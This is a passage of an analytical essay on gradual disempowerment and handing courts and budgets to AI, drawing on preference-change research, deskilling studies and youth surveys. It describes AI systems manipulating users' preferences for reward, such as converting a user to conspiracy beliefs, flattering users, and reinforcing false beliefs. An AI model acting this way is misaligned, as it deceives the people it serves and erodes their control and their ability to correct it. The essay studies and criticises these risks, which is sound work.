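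The encouraged students in Beijing would qualify as judges under Mill's rule, since they had lived with both censored and uncensored news, but they came nowhere near the agreement he wanted. East Germans would qualify too, because they had lived under both systems, and as a group they favoured more state provision than West Germans. Anyone who accepts Mill's rule should count that as evidence for the eastern approach to welfare. Most people would hesitate, because experience of a second system doesn't cancel the effects of the first, and the size of the gap between East and West Germans depended heavily on how long people had lived under Communism.

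A related difficulty, which Mill noticed, is that some people who have known higher pleasures give them up for lower ones. He explained that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant" that dies if people don't use it, leaving them no longer competent to judge. This might well be true of someone who has not had to think about public affairs for thirty years. But a defender of human control could also use this argument to dismiss anyone who disagrees. To use it fairly, they would need separate evidence that the capacity was gone, such as people's inability to follow an argument about a budget that their grandparents could have followed.

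After a handover, only the transitional generation would know both conditions, and its comparisons would be unreliable. Those who supported the handover would want to believe they had been right, while judges and civil servants who had lost their posts would want to believe it was a mistake. Most of this generation would have known human institutions in their youth, which people tend to remember fondly, and AI institutions when the institutions were new and probably at their clumsiest. Personal amnesia could also distort their memories of the old courts.

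These biases don't all point the same way, so if people who gained from the handover and people who lost from it agreed, that would be some evidence that their judgment was right. Researchers would have to collect their testimony early, while they still remembered the old institutions well. But these people could judge only the AI courts of their own lifetimes, which might be much worse than the ones their grandchildren used.

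### Giving people access again

Later generations can become competent judges of what they have missed if somebody lets them try it. The Beijing experiment shows that Elster's reversal test, which only offers people the option, is a bad test for those who never had it.

An AI-run city could run a better test by randomly assigning 1,000 residents who bring a dispute to two equal groups. Residents in the first group may ask for a human judge. Those in the second have their first case heard by a human judge, at the city's expense. Two years later, everyone can choose between an AI and a human judge for their next dispute, with a small fee for the human. Suppose 3% of the first group and 25% of the second choose a human. Looking only at the first group, we might have concluded that almost nobody misses human judges, but the difference would show that inexperience explains much of the low demand.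 If only 3% of each group chose a human, that would be good evidence that the residents' contentment isn't just a result of inexperience.

A third group could start with an unfamiliar AI court, to check whether people grow fond of anything the city pays for. Everybody would then use the ordinary courts for two years, which would give mere habit some time to wear off.

Having a human judge wouldn't show residents what human control is like, however, because a human judge can be as unresponsive to the public as any machine. To experience control, residents would need power with consequences, such as a binding vote on a tenth of the city's budget for several years. If officials could quietly overrule them, residents would attend meetings without having any control.

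Even a genuine trial of control would probably be biased against it. Residents would immediately notice the long evenings, the quarrels and some bad decisions, but they would see the value of control as a safeguard only if something went wrong. They could spend four years in budget meetings while the AI system made no serious mistakes, and reasonably decide that they had wasted their time. The students in Beijing had an easier comparison, because the censors left something out every week.

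## Claude users, endoscopists and Gen Z: early evidence from people who rely on AI

Many people already let an AI system tell them what to do, though usually in personal matters such as a relationship, a job or an illness rather than public ones such as a city budget. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this habit was reducing people's control over their own lives. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

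They define a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who has this potential however well he treats his patient, because he controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her own health. Claude has it when it confirms a user's belief that her family is conspiring against her, judges whether she is a good person, or writes messages that she sends to her boyfriend word for word.

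To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and graded the potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human reader's, which is a loose standard for a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate cases were more frequent, and the rate depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

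The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations people had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell Claude.

None of this measures human control. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, the woman who took her landlord to an AI court may be fully empowered, because she knows how the court works and sincerely approves of it. Under this standard, as under the definition of alignment in *Gradual Disempowerment*, her values count as her own even if AI systems taught them to her. The researchers accept that gradual disempowerment,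 which narrows what people are able to do, is a different and more permanent loss.

### What people rated highly

Anthropic lets users rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This held for each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential.

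When there were signs of actual harm, the ratings differed sharply by the kind of harm. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average. Some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of those beliefs, and most kept believing them. The share of thumbs up was well below average when people had acted against their own values on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts. Some had sent a former partner a message that Claude drafted, and afterwards told Claude that "it wasn't me".

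Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and users who expressed regret would be expected to rate the conversation badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because nobody can regret a belief while still thinking it true. Users' approval of these conversations depended on whether they had noticed the harm, so high ratings were poor evidence that no harm had occurred.

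Like the user who sent the message, a tenant who loses a case she should have won in an AI court can see what happened to her. But if people gradually lose control over a city's budget, there may be no moment when any of them can see what has happened.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. They do not regard deference as harmful in itself, and adults hand decisions to accountants and doctors all the time. If users know what they are doing and like it, their ratings reflect a considered preference. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which players accepted less money to decide for themselves, but choosing a project for profit is not much like working out what to write to an angry sister. The ratings are inconclusive because nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that left the decision to them.

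The study is also limited to Claude, and it follows single conversations rather than people. Users who rate conversations may be unusual, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, especially from about June 2025, but people were not necessarily growing more dependent. As Claude made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people would have used ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

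Ratings affect more than the individual user because developers train AI systems partly on what people prefer. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, on 360 prompts they designed to get an assistant to take over. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. This kind of training may not make people more dependent, but it doesn't reliably prevent dependence.

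### Doctors who lose a skill

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who uses satellite navigation is no worse off for being unable to steer by the stars. But skills also matter for human control, because people can overrule or replace an AI system only if some of them can still do its work.

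Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

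The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI system arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who attributed it partly to overreliance. Doctors would have trouble noticing such a decline in themselves, since they don't see the adenomas they miss.

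The study compared two periods without assigning doctors to them at random, so something else may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Consistent with these explanations, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI system switched on, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. But that difference is small enough to be chance, and the fall in unaided detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

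In the same figures, the apparent effect of AI depends on which unaided examinations it is compared with. Detection with AI was 25.3%, which was 2.9 points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months (22.4%) but 3.1 points lower than in unaided examinations before AI was introduced. Randomized trials normally compare aided and unaided examinations from the same period. As Budzyń and colleagues point out, these trials will exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in them have already lost some skill.

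A city that compared AI judges with human ones could make the same mistake. If its human judges heard only one case a month, they would probably do worse than their predecessors, and residents who tried both courts might reasonably prefer the AI one. Their preference would be informed, but we could learn little from it about the human courts the city used to have.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded with a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in which they object to calling all this a loss. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is off or wrong, and they recommend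 regular practice without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and other letters, describing their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

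| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the start and the end. Six of the thirteen endoscopists found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The trial could have missed a small loss, though, because it didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, and one of the less experienced doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase.

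A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. But doctors improve with practice over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. On present evidence, experienced doctors may become less sharp while they use AI, but there is little sign that this lasts after they stop.

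### Trainees who never learn it

An experienced doctor who stops using AI can recover a skill, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned it. Levartovsky and Kopylov raised this possibility in a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was running, as though they were waiting for its marks instead of searching. Trainees who learn this way might never develop a good endoscopist's search pattern.

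The Norwegian trial does not test this. Even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and they did further ones without AI in its first phase.

A study like the Polish one couldn't detect the problem at all, because it needs an earlier performance for comparison. Here are two invented doctors:

| | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after years with AI | Measured loss |
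|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before AI | 28% | 22% | 6 points |
| Trained with AI from the start | – | 18% | None to measure |

The younger doctor is worse at working unaided than doctors who trained without AI, but her own record shows no decline. Like a fisher who started work on a depleted sea, she has no reason to feel that she has lost anything. To detect the difference, researchers would have to compare her with doctors who trained without AI, who will eventually all have retired.

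Learning with AI could also make trainees better, because a system that marks every suspicious spot might teach them what to look for. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI later got better results than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so a difference in talent could easily explain the result. To find out whether AI training helps, hospitals will have to keep training some doctors without it while there are still people who can teach them.

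The distinction affects whether a later generation could take back its institutions. A country whose judges were just out of practice might restore its human courts within a few years, but one with no trained judges left would first have to rebuild the training.

### How the young see AI

Many of the first people to grow up with AI assistants are unhappy with them. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup surveyed more than 1,500 Gen Z Americans, aged 14 to 29. About half used AI at least once a week, much as in the previous year, but 42% said it made them anxious and 31% said angry. Only 22% were excited, down 14 points from the previous year, and 18% were hopeful.

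People who used AI daily felt better about it than people who never used it. Among daily users, 28% were anxious and 18% angry, compared with 60% and 59% of those who never used it. Using AI may lead people to like it, but people who already like it will also use it more. The share of daily users who were excited fell by 18 points in a year, so familiarity is not making them steadily happier.

Many young people see drawbacks to AI. K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, reports that in the same survey 74% of school pupils and 83% of the adults thought AI tools for finishing tasks faster would probably make learning harder. Gallup also found that 69% of those with jobs would trust work done without AI more than work done with it. Older people seem to be passing on their own worries. Of the pupils, 59% had talked to their parents about AI, and most of those conversations covered the risk of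 relying on it too much, so in these families, at least, generational amnesia has not set in.

Work is another large worry. In a poll by CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 34 expected AI to hurt their careers (凤凰网, *美媒最新调查*, 2026). The European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers (Stan, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, 2026). The worry extends beyond young people in rich countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both jobs and inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

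*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes suspicion, mistrust and fatalism among 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, although only 3% said they had lost a job to AI. People who feel sure that AI will take over whatever they do may be closer to adapting, as Elster's fox did, than their anger suggests.

These answers are mostly about work, study and daily life. Someone may dread losing her job to AI and still prefer an AI judge to a slow or prejudiced human one. The CNBC poll is somewhat more relevant to public decisions. Three quarters of its respondents wanted the federal government or independent experts, rather than AI companies, to regulate AI, and only 8% wanted no regulation. But people who want AI regulated this way could still want it to play a large part in government, and a poll of people under 35 cannot show whether older people feel differently.

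Age groups now differ little in their general views of AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of those aged 30 to 49. A separate Pew report, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), found that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. These findings don't support the idea that young people are more willing than their elders to let AI decide court cases or budgets, but general worry about AI is weak evidence on that question.

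### Why one survey cannot show a trend

Even a clear gap between the young and the old in 2026 would not show where later generations were heading, because attitudes can change a lot in five years. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose by 24 points over the same years, which means it started at about 31%.

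| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 30 | 31% | 55% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% |

In 2021 young people were less worried about AI than adults as a whole, but five years later they were slightly more worried than average. Too few people had died or come of age in that time to explain a change this large, so most of it must have come from people changing their minds, probably as AI improved and they began to fear for their jobs. The 2021 gap was therefore a poor basis for predicting that concern would fade as younger people replaced older ones.

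Within Gen Z, people aged 14 to 21 use AI more regularly than those aged 22 and over and are less anxious about it, according to Gallup data reported by The Up and Up, a newsletter about young people. This could be an early sign of a generation that takes AI for granted, since the younger group encountered AI at school and the older group mostly did not. Or the younger group may be less anxious because few of them are looking for work.

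To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the survey later. Suppose 35% of 16-year-olds and 48% of 24-year-olds are anxious about AI in 2026. In 2034 the 16-year-olds will be 24. If 48% of them are anxious then, they have probably reached the age at which people worry about jobs. If the figure is still 35%, they may differ from people born eight years earlier. Researchers would also need to survey other age groups in 2034 to rule out a period effect, such as a recession.

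Such a study would still be about people who grew up with human teachers, judges and ministers. Like the Luddites, Gen Z is mostly defending what it has or expected to get.

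## Plastic trees in Los Angeles: choosing what later people will want

Early in 1972 Los Angeles County put about 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a 1.68-mile stretch of Jefferson Boulevard. A new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil on the median strip, too little for real trees. The plastic plants had factory-made leaves and branches wired to plumbing pipes, and they stood in concrete planters among epoxy-coated rocks. Time magazine reported the cost as $74,504, about $83 a plant, along with the county's argument that nobody would have to water or prune them.

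Some residents were outraged. Time reported the following month that somebody had set fire to many of the trees and sawed up others. The county replaced them but decided to sign no more contracts for plastic plants. Garden clubs feared for the city's reputation and schoolchildren worried that birds would have nowhere to nest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Real Race Never Ends in L.A* (1997). The county removed the plants in 1976, after about four years, so nobody found out whether children who grew up with plastic trees would miss real ones.

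### Teaching people to like substitutes

The planning scholar Martin Krieger wrote *What's Wrong With Plastic Trees?* (1971) before the county planted any such trees. The working paper, which he later developed into an article for *Science*, argued that people learn to want rare landscapes, and that governments could steer this learning toward landscapes that are cheap to supply. He wrote that plastic trees could give most people "the feeling that they are experiencing nature".

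If real forests are running out, teaching people to enjoy a substitute will leave them less frustrated, and Breakey's Stoics would see some sense in that. A few people choose artificial nature without being taught to. Sagoff (1974) describes L. D. Beachene of Oklahoma City, who spent $7,000 on artificial turf and shrubs. His neighbours thought he was crazy until a drought ruined every lawn except his. But Beachene had lived among real lawns and knew what he was giving up, whereas a child who had seen only plastic ones would not know.

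The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe replied to Krieger in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974 and revised for a 1976 book. Tribe accepts that policy analysts can take account of beauty, wilderness and other things without a market price. Analysts studying the Delaware River had already put dollar values on the swimming, fishing and boating that cleaner water would allow. He objects that analysts treat every value as something people happen to want. That approach favors plastic trees once people have learned to like them, because real trees cost more to look after.

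The policy also helps shape what people will want. Tribe compares analysts who ignore this to a marksman firing at a target connected to his own arm. When he asks whether we want our children to live in a plastic world, he adds "and enjoy", because their enjoyment is part of what we are deciding and so can't settle the decision.

Tribe thinks people who argue only about wants can lose the convictions they started with. Suppose someone opposes a strip mine out of sympathy for the animals it would kill. The legal test is how the mine would affect people, so she argues that hikers will lose a view. Analysts can put a price on the view and compare it with the price of coal. After enough hearings, she may start to think of the wilderness that way herself. Something similar could happen to defenders of human courts who rely entirely on surveys of litigants' satisfaction.

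Tribe's main alternative is to recognise that nature has claims of its own, perhaps by appointing legal guardians for forests and rivers. This approach doesn't help much with human control over institutions. A forest might matter even if nobody wanted it, but such control matters only because of what it does for people, or because exercising it is part of a good life.

Two of Tribe's other ideas apply better here. First, he argues that a process can matter apart from its results. Convicting an innocent man after a fair trial is different from lynching him, and Tribe denies that music made by a computer is fully equivalent to the work of a living orchestra. If he is right, a society might lose something by giving up human judges even if the verdicts stayed as good. Second, he argues that a society should choose processes that keep change possible and don't let any one species or set of ideals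 dominate forever. By that standard, a handover that people could reverse would be much easier to defend than one they couldn't.

### Counting on smaller wants

Brian Barry, who reviewed *Sour Grapes* in 1983, later took up the plastic trees in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1999), which asks what we should preserve for later generations. He rejects the answer that we should preserve their ability to satisfy their wants as well as we satisfy ours, because they might learn to be satisfied with artificial turf, plastic trees and electronic birds. He thinks we could not help believing that something horrible had happened to people who did not miss real grass, trees and birds.

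In his review, Barry had asked why people shouldn't lose their taste for what they can't get. The two positions are compatible. A man who stops wanting what he can't have may be rational, but whoever took it from him can't treat his contentment as compensation. A trustee who spends a child's inheritance still owes the money even if he has raised the child to have no interest in it. Barry argues only that the choosing generation may not count on people having learned to want less, which doesn't require us to think that the later generation is irrational or miserable.

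Barry proposes, roughly, that later people should be able to live well by their own idea of a good life, and that this should include being able to live well by ours. A city that brought in AI judges might meet this requirement if it kept human judges available, but it would not if it closed the human courts, however few people objected.

The claim that something horrible has happened is open to dispute, because the people making it grew up with birds. The point about what the later generation was owed is more secure, because it holds even if plastic trees are fine, provided that generation was owed real ones. Whether people are owed human control is a separate question.

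In *The Abolition of Man* (1944), C. S. Lewis argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is usually power that some people have over others, and that over time it becomes "the power of earlier generations over later ones". Parents who choose their children's traits, or planners who decide what children will value, exercise this power, and the children cannot object. Lewis adds that each generation also resists its predecessors by rejecting their traditions and changing what they built. But if one generation learned to form its descendants' values completely, he argues, those descendants would be weaker than anyone before them, even if they owned wonderful machines.

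Every generation influences the next one, so Lewis needs to explain why his objection doesn't apply to all schooling. He answers that traditional teachers believed what they taught and were bound by it themselves, whereas the planners he feared would stand outside all values and pick some for other people. This suggests that the choosing generation shouldn't have its grandchildren learn from an AI-run school's lessons about courts and governments unless it would accept those lessons as honest itself.

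A gradual handover may have no planner. The choosing generation would leave AI systems to shape its descendants' values without determining what those values will be. That may be less sinister than what Lewis described, but it could still leave the descendants with little power to resist.

### Scoring a handover

Keeping human control also shapes what later people will want, because children who grow up with human courts will probably come to value them. In the following table, three groups score each policy from 0 to 10. All the scores are invented.

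| Who is judging | Keep human control | Hand over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Present people | 10 | 4 |
| People raised under human control | 9 | 3 |
| People raised after a handover | 2 | 9 |

Suppose a planner judges each policy by how the people it produces rate it. Whether people keep control of their institutions or hand it to AI, their descendants rate the choice 9. The two policies tie, even though each group of descendants would hate to live under the other's institutions.

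If people raised after a handover were slightly more contented, with a score of 9.1, the planner would have to recommend the handover even if the courts and budgets were no better. Schools could produce the extra tenth of a point by making children a little easier to please, so under this rule a policy can win approval by shaping the people who judge it.

If we judge by present wants, we get the opposite answer, by 10 to 4. This removes the incentive to make later people easier to please, but it also leaves them no say in a decision they will live with for much longer than we will.

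A vote among the three groups doesn't help either. Two of them prefer human control, but only one of the two groups of descendants will ever exist, and the choice determines which. As with the Singur survey, the scores may not be comparable, because a 9 from people who expect a lot could reflect a better life than a 9 from people who expect little.

### An AI system that can change its judges

AI developers face a version of this problem with every system that learns from people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes it using the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. The model includes the states the world can be in, the possible actions, and the probabilities of what each action leads to. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores the step in which action a takes the world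 from state s to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

This works if the scores reflect what a person wants and her wants don't change. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for her cognitive state, which covers her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's actions can change θ as well as s. Two versions of the same person may then give the same step different scores. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the scores of every version she could become, as is the case in the invented handover.

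In their simplest example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that maximises the total will convert Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

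Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can have two sets of preferences and can't go back after switching. If the average score per step would be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, a system that maximizes the total of the scores the person gives at each step will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead.

The same arithmetic applies to generations. In the table, present people lose 6 points from a handover. If people raised after it scored their lives at 9.5 instead of 9, each later generation would offset half a point of that loss. Twelve generations would cancel it, and the thirteenth would put the handover ahead. If the difference were only 0.1, the handover would take 61 generations to come out ahead, but a planner who looked that far ahead would still recommend it.

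They compare eight rules for whose preferences should count. The last column applies each rule to the invented scores.

| Rule | Whose preferences count | Main trouble | Result for the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please | Keep control, unless later people are more contented for long enough |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores everything she objected to on the way | Tie at 9 |
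| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences | Keep control |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI system | Can't help her improve on that course | Keep control, if people would have gone on valuing it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence on how they develop | Often permits little except doing nothing | Handover forbidden |
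| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Limits what the system can do and still allows some influence | Keep control |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | May permit only doing nothing | Handover forbidden |

Initial reward gives a system no credit for changing anyone's mind, but it isn't always safe. If Bob started out as a believer and later recovered, the system would convert him again, because it would still be serving his original wishes. The rule can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. The system makes him a poet and keeps him at it, although each step scores −10 by his new preferences.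 A choosing generation that prized self-government could do this to its grandchildren by requiring them to attend committee meetings they detested.

A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to try to change people for later gain, but it may still change them by accident. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and leaves the reader more cynical later. Gradual disempowerment could happen in a similar way if each office looked only at this year's savings.

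Applying the natural shifts rule requires estimating what people would have come to want if the AI system had done nothing. That might be possible for a music app that only some people use, but nobody could say what people in 2080 would have wanted in a world without AI.

Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the eight. It permits influence only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. If several policies qualify, the system must not pick one if another would be better for some version of the person and worse for none. Teaching an adult to read might pass, but the handover does not, and neither does converting Bob, because Bob as he is now would object.

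Most of the rules favour human control in this example, partly because of how the example is set up. Carroll and colleagues point out that the story can change without changing the mathematics. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with a treatment for addiction that Bob resents at first and is later grateful for, the scores could be identical, yet many people would now want the system to go ahead. So we can't determine which influence is acceptable from the scores alone, even if we know them perfectly.

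Some systems already resemble the weaker rules. Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. Chatbot training in which people compare finished answers is close to final reward, which may be one reason chatbots flatter users. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

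### Governing how wants form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose governing that influence instead of trying to prevent it. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and more abstract values. A music app may change what someone wants to hear tonight without affecting her values, while a school run by AI could affect all four. They consider changes acceptable if the person's values stay coherent, she endorses them on reflection, they rest on sound beliefs, the system does not manipulate her, and she becomes better able to deal with an uncertain future.

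A contented later generation could easily meet some of these conditions. Its values might fit together well, and its members might endorse them after careful thought. But they would be reflecting with values and habits of thought learned from AI systems, so their endorsement offers only limited reassurance. The condition about beliefs is harder to meet, because schools would have to give an honest account of what human institutions were like, including how ordinary people could change them. The last condition would fail if people had no way to replace a system that went wrong.

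In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) had earlier separated preferences about what to want from preferences about how one comes to want it. A smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes. Another person may be happy with her tastes but object to having got them from hidden advertising. The second kind is useful here because it lets people object to how they were influenced even if they like the result.

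But small children have no such preferences, and by the time they do, their upbringing will have influenced what they prefer. If their parents' preferences count instead, Lewis's problem returns. Franklin and colleagues see a similar difficulty in asking what people would want after calm reflection with full information, because someone has to decide that calm reflection is the right way to find out, and some people think their emotions are a better guide.

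In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) gives satisfaction a smaller role and warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. So a judge should also ask whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and take part in governing the systems that shape their choices. These criteria have an advantage over the scores in the table because making people easier to please would not improve the results.

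For the woman who took her landlord to an AI court, these questions are mostly practical, such as whether she could have asked for a human judge. She would have to move to escape her city's budget, and moving would help only if another city did things differently.

Ruan's account, like Nussbaum's list, can't persuade anyone who doubts that people need human control of the systems, because taking part in governing them is already a form of that control. The ability to revise one's aims is a better place to start. Someone can be entirely happy with AI courts and still want to be able to change her mind, because she knows she might be wrong.

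Ruan also holds that gains in convenience cannot make up for severe losses of agency. Under that rule, a planner could not offset the loss of control with quicker trials, but somebody must still decide how much loss is severe. Ruan leaves formal models and measurement for later work, so planners cannot yet use the theory to reach an answer for any actual city.

### Whether our own attachment is adapted

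A defender of the handover can reply that people today have adapted too, since they rate human control a 10 without having known anything else. If so, the conditions about reflection and revision may just be our own habits presented as neutral rules.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this kind of bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease a quantity, she needs to explain why the present amount is about right. If she can't, she may be attached to the status quo. This test is unrelated to Elster's test of giving the fox his grapes back. Bostrom and Ord applied it to human intelligence, which many people wanted neither to raise nor to lower.

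We can ask someone who opposes reducing human control whether she wants to increase it. Should voters decide individual criminal trials, or town meetings set interest rates? Most defenders of human control would say no, so they need to explain why we should keep roughly the present amount.

A person who thinks that citizens already have too little control, and who would welcome cheaper appeals or binding citizens' assemblies, isn't defending the status quo. Others may say that courts need independence from voters as well as accountability to them, and that centuries of experience have produced a tolerable balance. That argument is weaker, because countries with very different amounts of public control all have long histories.

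A better explanation is that delegating too little is easier to correct than delegating too much. A town that takes on too many decisions can delegate some of them next year, but a town that gives up the power to decide may be unable to get it back, especially if it no longer has anyone who can do the work. A later generation could accept this reason without having grown up with human institutions. But it supports keeping a handover reversible, not keeping every office as it is.

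The test is equally awkward for the later generation. If the woman wants neither to bring back human judges nor to abolish elections, she has to explain why the amount of control she grew up with happens to be the right amount.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which an invented city can illustrate. Human judges there decide 1,000 disputes a year. A housing crisis is about to add 400 more, so the city gives 400 cases to an AI court to keep its judges from being overwhelmed. When the crisis ends, the AI court still takes 400 cases and the judges decide only 600. Would we want the city to close the AI court so that the judges decide all 1,000 again? If not, and the expense of closing it isn't the reason, we should suspect that using AI for 400 cases would have been a good idea even without the crisis.

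This seems a reasonable argument for some use of AI in courts. But the city could repeat it when the judges had 600 cases, and again when they had 200, until they had none. Each step might look sensible, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. The number of cases people decide is only a rough measure of their control, though. A city could let AI decide 400 cases and lose little control if anyone could appeal to a human judge and the council could close the AI court. That would protect people's control better than having judges decide 1,000 cases with no right of appeal.

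### When changed values were progress

Some of the best changes in history went against what many people wanted at the time. Tribe warned in his essay that treating the existing order as sacred could freeze it "with all its faults and inadequacies" and leave its victims where they were. He cited the movements for the rights of black people, women and children as examples of growing moral awareness. A slaveholder in 1800 might have given slavery 10 and abolition 1. Under unambiguous desirability, he could have vetoed abolition even though his great-grandchildren might have reversed the scores.

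Enslaved people had present wants too, and they did not need a later generation to tell them that slavery was bad. A planner who consulted only slaveholders would have gone wrong by leaving out the people with the most at stake. So abolition is a good reason to ask whose wants the planner is counting, but a poor reason to ignore present wants.

Women's suffrage is a closer parallel, because some women opposed it and it concerned control over government. Swiss men rejected it in a national vote in 1959 and approved it in 1971. Twelve years is too short for a new generation to account for most of that change, so many men must have changed their minds. They could watch women voting in neighbouring countries. Their change of view deserves more trust than one that happened only because the people who disagreed had died.

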